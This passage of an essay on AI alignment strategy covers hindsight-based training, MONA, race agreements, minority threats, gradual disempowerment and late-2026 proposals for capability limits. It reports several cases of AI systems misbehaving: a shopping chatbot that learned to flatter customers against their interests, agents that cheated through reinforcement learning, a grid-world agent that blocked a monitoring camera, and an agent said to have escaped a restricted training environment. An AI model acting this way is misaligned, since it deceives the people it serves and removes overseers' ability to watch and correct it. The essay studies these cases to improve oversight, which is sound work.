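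In the alternative method, the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the result. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. During training, a larger language model stood in for the human customers. The two kinds of shopping chatbot were then tested on 200 people. The measure of true benefit was −1 if a purchase did not meet the customer's needs, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

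| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot had learned to please customers against their interests, and they could not tell until they learned what they had bought. This is compatible with Uesato's warning about hindsight because the two concern different mistakes. Immediate ratings fail here because customers make bad predictions under the chatbot's influence. Simulated hindsight corrects those predictions, and it works because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. In the example of the woman's savings, the AI has changed what she thinks of the outcome, so showing her the outcome would not correct her judgment.

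Liang and colleagues also call their method decoupling, but it separates the forecast from the chatbot's words. The person the chatbot talked to still gives the rating, whereas Everitt's form of decoupling would have someone else give it. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent trained on hindsight could learn longer tricks that nobody detects, as the agent in the loan experiment did. They would keep basing approval on foresight and use other methods to discourage flattery.

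A delegation scheme could combine the two ideas by showing simulated consequences to a judge who has not lived through them. The shopping experiment supports only the first part, and only for consequences a customer can understand immediately. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated causes over a longer period.

### What safer training costs

An aligned AI can still compete if it is somewhat less capable, but not if it misses whole classes of effective strategy. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an AI trained with MONA would miss such strategies in some cases. Their example comes from the match in which the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored each move in advance would probably have discouraged it.

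How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. If approval reflects how well a perfect player would do, the agent plays perfectly. MONA can therefore produce superhuman results, but only if the approval is good enough. It also gives an aligned AI no way to discover the value of a resource that its overseers consistently underrate.

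Short-sighted training could make an AI particularly bad at acquiring flexible influence, because the benefits of such influence often come late. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) proves a related result about choosing experiments. Suppose a scientist can answer a question by direct tests that cost 1,000 in total, or by building an instrument in four steps that cost 10 each and then running one test for another 10. A planner that looks only three steps ahead can't see the instrument producing any information, so the first step looks no better than spending 10 to do nothing. It chooses the direct tests, which cost twenty times as much as building and using the instrument. The theorem shows that for any limit on how far a planner looks ahead, there are problems in which the waste is arbitrarily large.

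MONA's approval is meant to correct this, because an overseer can reward the first step of building the instrument, but only if she knows that the instrument will be useful. Letting the agent look a little further ahead is not a reliable substitute. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that considers one step earns 91 points, while one that considers two earns −91. In the grid world, looking further ahead usually improved performance, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

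In several of these experiments, safer training lowered the model's score but improved its work. The MONA model wrote better programs, and the shopping chatbot trained on hindsight served its customers better. That chatbot also improved on tests unrelated to shopping. Its average on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered the average to 0.43. A rival that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also be worse at real ones, and so a weaker competitor.

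In the loan experiment, the ordinary model made more accurate decisions by the standard of its data because it used nationality. The MONA model was less accurate because it followed its designers' rule against using nationality, and better training would not remove that gap. A competing lender without the rule would keep the advantage.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring would usually be enough. They intended it for AI whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. Developers would then have to accept its drawbacks just as such strategies were becoming most valuable to their competitors.

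## Agreements that limit competition during the transition

An aligned AI has to match its rivals only if nothing else holds them back. Christiano thinks a large majority of humans could simply stop a minority from doing harm, and in that case their AI would not need to be as fast. How much slower it could be depends on how much the restraint reduces the rival's growth. In the earlier example, a rival that started with 1% of all resources and grew 10 percentage points faster each year caught up after 46 years. An agreement that halved this growth advantage would double the time to 92 years, and one that removed it would keep each side's share of resources constant.

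Christiano mentions taxing savers as one way to limit competition. If people spend 1% of their wealth each year and a rival spends nothing, an annual tax of 1% on the rival's wealth would stop it from gaining on them. People's AI would not have to be as thrifty as the rival, but someone would have to find out what the rival owned and be able to collect the tax. That is easiest while the rival is small, because a rival that controlled half of everything could refuse to pay.

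Wei Dai suggested that people might prevent unaligned AIs from arising, either through an agreement between governments or by building a decisive lead. Pursuing a lead makes competitiveness matter more at first, because the aligned AI has to stay ahead of everyone else until it can stop them. Every group that hopes to lead then has a reason to skimp on safety. The winner would also have power over everyone else, so the AI would be guided by the winner's far-future judgment unless the winner chose to share the decision. An agreement between governments avoids this, but it works only if nearly everyone able to build a powerful AI joins and stays in.

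### Races that both sides would rather avoid

Whether rivals would join an agreement depends on what they want. Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave every participant worse off from conflicts in which one side gains by having different values. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two AI companies in a race that both would rather avoid.

| This company | If the other goes slowly | If the other races |
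|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | 3 | 1 |
| Races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had gone slowly. Both would therefore welcome an agreement to go slowly, if they could trust each other to keep it.

Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a company that races in secret, and if they do, the agreement collapses and both companies race. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + 2d, which is less than 3 only if d is above one half. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make commitments easier to trust. Wei Dai was less sure that coordination would become easy, even in the long run, and cited Hanson's view that governance is hard.

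Rivals with conflicting goals can still reach an agreement. An AI that wants paperclips would sign a treaty if it expected the treaty to yield more paperclips than a war. An agreement can fail if a rival enjoys the race itself, as an AI with locust-like values would. In the table, suppose one company gets a bonus b from racing, whatever the result. Mutual racing is then worth 2 + b to that company, so it prefers the agreement only if b is less than 1. Even a smaller bonus makes cheating more tempting. At b = 0.5, inspectors would have to catch more than 75% of secret racing to deter it, instead of more than 50%.

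This matters because real rivals are likely to be only partly locust-like. When an audience member pointed out that the first locust-like agents would be only half locusts, Carlsmith replied that the same remedies apply to anything that pushes the world in that direction. An agreement might restrain a company with a mild taste for growth if the checks were good. It would not restrain a rival with b above 1, and people who slowed down unilaterally to set an example would only fall behind, which Carlsmith compares to cooperating with a leopard.

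### Control strong enough to stop the rest

The usual answer to rivals that no agreement can satisfy is to prevent them from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith's examples of what this could involve include a ban on creating agents with certain values and enforced limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

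Carlsmith argues that people should judge strong control by the version they are likely to get, but they tend to judge it by their favourite version, in which wise officials ban only what ought to be banned. The likely version might be a totalitarian state, or just an incompetent one that protects itself from newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. It could also end experiment and discovery. Stagnation would be particularly bad for people who are waiting to learn what is good, because they would lose the reflection they had given up growth to protect.

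Control might also fail. The controllers would need to foresee changes in their environment and conflicts inside their own organisation, and keep their values from drifting without freezing them. Selection for growth happens among companies, ideas and political movements as well as among AIs, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone could stop all of it, or that it is clear what stopping it would mean. Counting missiles is much easier for an inspector than telling whether a company expands to serve its owners or because it has come to value expansion for its own sake.

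One audience member proposed allowing all values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be smaller if only a narrow range of values had to be stopped, but said people would first have to check for other ways good values might lose. Another audience member suggested that liberal democracies already do something like this when they put targeted limits on markets. Carlsmith said his own view was fairly close to that. He thinks the best futures would require considerable restraint on competition, despite the risks.

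The case for control is strongest where a single failure would be permanent. A ban on releasing engineered plagues, for example, needs to restrict only a few activities, and people with almost any values can support it. Limiting how fast anyone grows, by contrast, requires rules that cover every business and last for as long as growth brings an advantage.

### Threats from a small minority

A majority that can outvote and outspend a minority may still be vulnerable to blackmail. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, and the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. He lists this as a failure of strategy stealing because the majority cannot usefully copy the threat.

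Suppose a threat either works or ends in destruction, which leaves everyone with nothing. The minority has 1% now and would have 50% if its threat worked, so it gains on average if the chance of success is above 2%. The majority could also threaten destruction to get the minority's last 1%, but it would be risking the 99% it already has, so it would need a chance of success above 99% to gain on average.

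If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, and the minority has a probability t of carrying out the threat, its expected share is 0.99 × (1 − t). Refusing is better if t is below about 49.5%. This calculation assumes a single threat, but a majority that gives in once should expect more demands. If five small groups in turn each took half of what the majority had left, it would end up with about 3%. If it refused all five, and each had a 10% chance of carrying out its threat, there would be a 59% chance that the world survived with the majority's share intact.

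A firm policy of refusal may also reduce the number of threats, since a group that cares about its own 1% gains nothing from a threat that never works. The policy does not deter a group that does not care whether the world survives.

Refusing to give in to threats works best if people adopt the policy before anyone makes a threat and if nobody can revoke it under pressure. But an AI that keeps choices open is meant to leave such questions to later people, who will know more. People might have to decide this one early, which is the kind of hasty decision that worried Wei Dai. They could instead keep small groups from getting the means of destruction, but Carlsmith notes that dangerous technologies that anyone can use create much the same demand for top-down control as locusts do. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is but says he could imagine it being a big deal.

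### Why explicit goals make alliances easier

Small groups could also gain an advantage by combining. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and both can state their goals exactly. They can remove any reason for conflict between them by building a single successor that values the two products in agreed proportions and giving it everything they own.

People who have not decided what they want cannot do this, because they have no finished goals to put into the successor. They can still start a joint venture, but they need a way to govern what it produces. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the concern that AIs controlling 1% of resources might merge into one very efficient coalition, while humans fail to form 99 coalitions that work as well.

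The damage depends on how much more efficient the merged AIs become. If merging made them ten times as effective, once and for all, their share of total influence would rise from 1% to about 9%. Christiano does not expect a big problem, because he thinks people who want flexible influence have reasonable ways to cooperate:

- **Lotteries.** A hundred people with 1% each could hold a draw for the whole. Each would still have 1% on average, and the winner could run everything without a committee.
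- **Shared proceeds.** Partners could divide what a joint venture earns and decide separately, or negotiate later, what to do with their portions.
- **Votes.** Members could leave most decisions to a manager but keep the right to overrule certain uses of the resources.

A lottery suits people whose plans improve in proportion to their resources, but it suits others badly. Someone who wants to protect wilderness, and needs a tenth of all resources to do it fully, can achieve a tenth of her aim with a 1% share. The lottery would instead give her a 1% chance of achieving all of it, which is ten times worse on average. Christiano's version partly solves this by delaying the draw. People would pool their resources now, take time to become wiser, and bargain over the future before they know who will win. Since anyone might lose, most people could agree that the winner must leave a tenth of everything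 wild.

These arrangements require people to trust that the winner of a lottery will honour the bargain and do something tolerable, and that no partner will demand concessions by threatening to misuse his share. The arrangements therefore work better among people who are unsure what they want than among people who already hate each other's plans.

### A long reflection and the risk of lock-in

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have developed the idea of a *long reflection*, which also centers on delaying the largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then think carefully about what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue it. In Ord's view, people could act before they finished this thinking, but they would need enough confidence in their broad direction before taking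 any bold step that might be irreversible.

The delegation chain needs something similar. Each person in it has to do little, but it depends on nobody settling the future before the chain finishes. *Lock-in* means that a set of values or institutions becomes so entrenched that later people cannot change it. AI could make lock-in easier, because a ruler's successors usually have ideas of their own, while an AI instructed to enforce the ruler's wishes could do so indefinitely without reconsidering them.

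In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill pointed out that to keep people free to change their minds, a society may paradoxically have to lock in certain rules, such as protections for free debate and for those who want to leave. Such rules carry the same risk of error as any other permanent ban.

Temporary agreements are less dangerous but may not last long enough. If an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting a decade but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. An agreement could plausibly last long enough for people to learn to align AI. To protect centuries of reflection, people would have to keep renewing it, or use the first decades to reach a position where they no longer need it.

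Hanson has objected to the long reflection, arguing that ordinary choices continually add up to irreversible changes and that a government would have to control an enormous range of behaviour to prevent them all. This is a good objection to a complete standstill but a weaker one to Ord's version, which has to delay only the few decisions that could shape everything after them, such as who may claim other galaxies. People would still disagree about which decisions those are.

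More recently, MacAskill has used the word *viatopia* for an intermediate state from which a society could guide itself to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably face little risk of catastrophe, contain many moral views and make its major decisions thoughtfully. This description gives an AI more specific guidance than an instruction to preserve options. For example, the AI could check whether power was becoming concentrated without knowing how anyone ought to use it. But a viatopia also has to remain stable while less patient people compete within it.

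### How people could lose influence to obedient AIs

Even if every AI serves its user, people as a whole may lose control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure on institutions to do what people want.

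This can happen without any AI rebelling. A factory owner replaces her staff because her competitors have done so, and her AI carries out the change as she wishes. A government then collects most of its taxes from automated companies and has less reason to fear a strike or an angry middle class. The companies use their money to win laws that make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues stress this mutual reinforcement because people who lose influence over the economy would normally turn to the state for help.

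A good AI would probably warn its user, but the factory owner would still lose her business if she alone kept her staff. To that extent, most participants might prefer to avoid this race, and their AIs could help them negotiate an agreement. Carlsmith treats the concern as another case in which good values are themselves a handicap.

The argument also exposes a gap in the strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns how much influence humans have in total, not how that influence is divided among them. The assumption could hold perfectly even if a thousand owners controlled 99% of all resources and everyone else had nothing. Billions of people could each have a loyal AI with no resources to manage. They could reflect for as long as they liked and reach excellent conclusions, but nobody would have to act on those conclusions.

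Keeping human workers essential would be one way to preserve their bargaining power. Carlsmith thinks this would require massive limits on competition in the long run, and doubts that it is the right path. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who want people's long-term role to be "deciding what is worth doing". That is close to people's role in the delegation chain. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this role would last by itself, since institutions that no longer need people can ignore their decisions. To keep it, people would need ownership or legal powers that still worked after their labour had lost its value.

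### Proposals from late 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies slow the development of the most advanced systems using a shared measure called *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

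Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

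The limits would apply to aligned AI too. Altman and Brockman's reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues hope that people can benefit from plans they will never understand by asking honest questions about the results. A limit would give people more time to learn whether that works, and an aligned AI would have to match only the strongest system the rules allowed. But any lead that careful companies had could shrink as they waited at the limit and careless ones caught up.

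OpenAI's behaviour suggests that AI developers are partly in a race they would like to escape. Constantin reports that in September the company temporarily stopped developing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, and that it described the competitive disadvantage as real. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also suggested an international body able to slow AI development, shortly after its rival Anthropic called for an option to pause. Such statements require little sacrifice until a limit stops someone from doing something profitable. Publishing perplexity scores requires slightly more, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

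Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He considers the measure an excellent research tool, but thinks that as a limit it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that perplexity measures. That push would be unfortunate because the agents in the coding and loan experiments learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. A limit on computing power would also have gaps. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

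Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He compared 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using an index that combines many capability tests. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit could at most cut progress to about half its normal rate, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

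At those rates, a company that obeyed the limit would fall about six months behind an unrestrained rival each year. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, especially if companies at the limit put all their effort into other kinds of improvement. He also gives an extreme example of gaming, a model that never produces the letter Z. The model has infinite perplexity because it treats any text containing a Z as impossible, yet it could be as capable as its makers liked.

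The Paris Call of 9 November has more signatories but does not limit capability or speed. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise common methods of evaluation, independent testing of models "where appropriate", and early warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Such mechanisms would help people stop an AI they had recognised as dangerous, but would not slow a racing company. The text sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks effective enforcement.

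The declaration is still changing. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and called for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. By the next day, the Government.nl version listed nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. It also added verification to those aims. An agreement between racing companies needs verification most, but the text does not explain how it would work.

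Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, so some of the most important competitors have made no promise. The shutdown promise is also limited to operations within a developer's control. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, the company cannot shut down the copies other people run.
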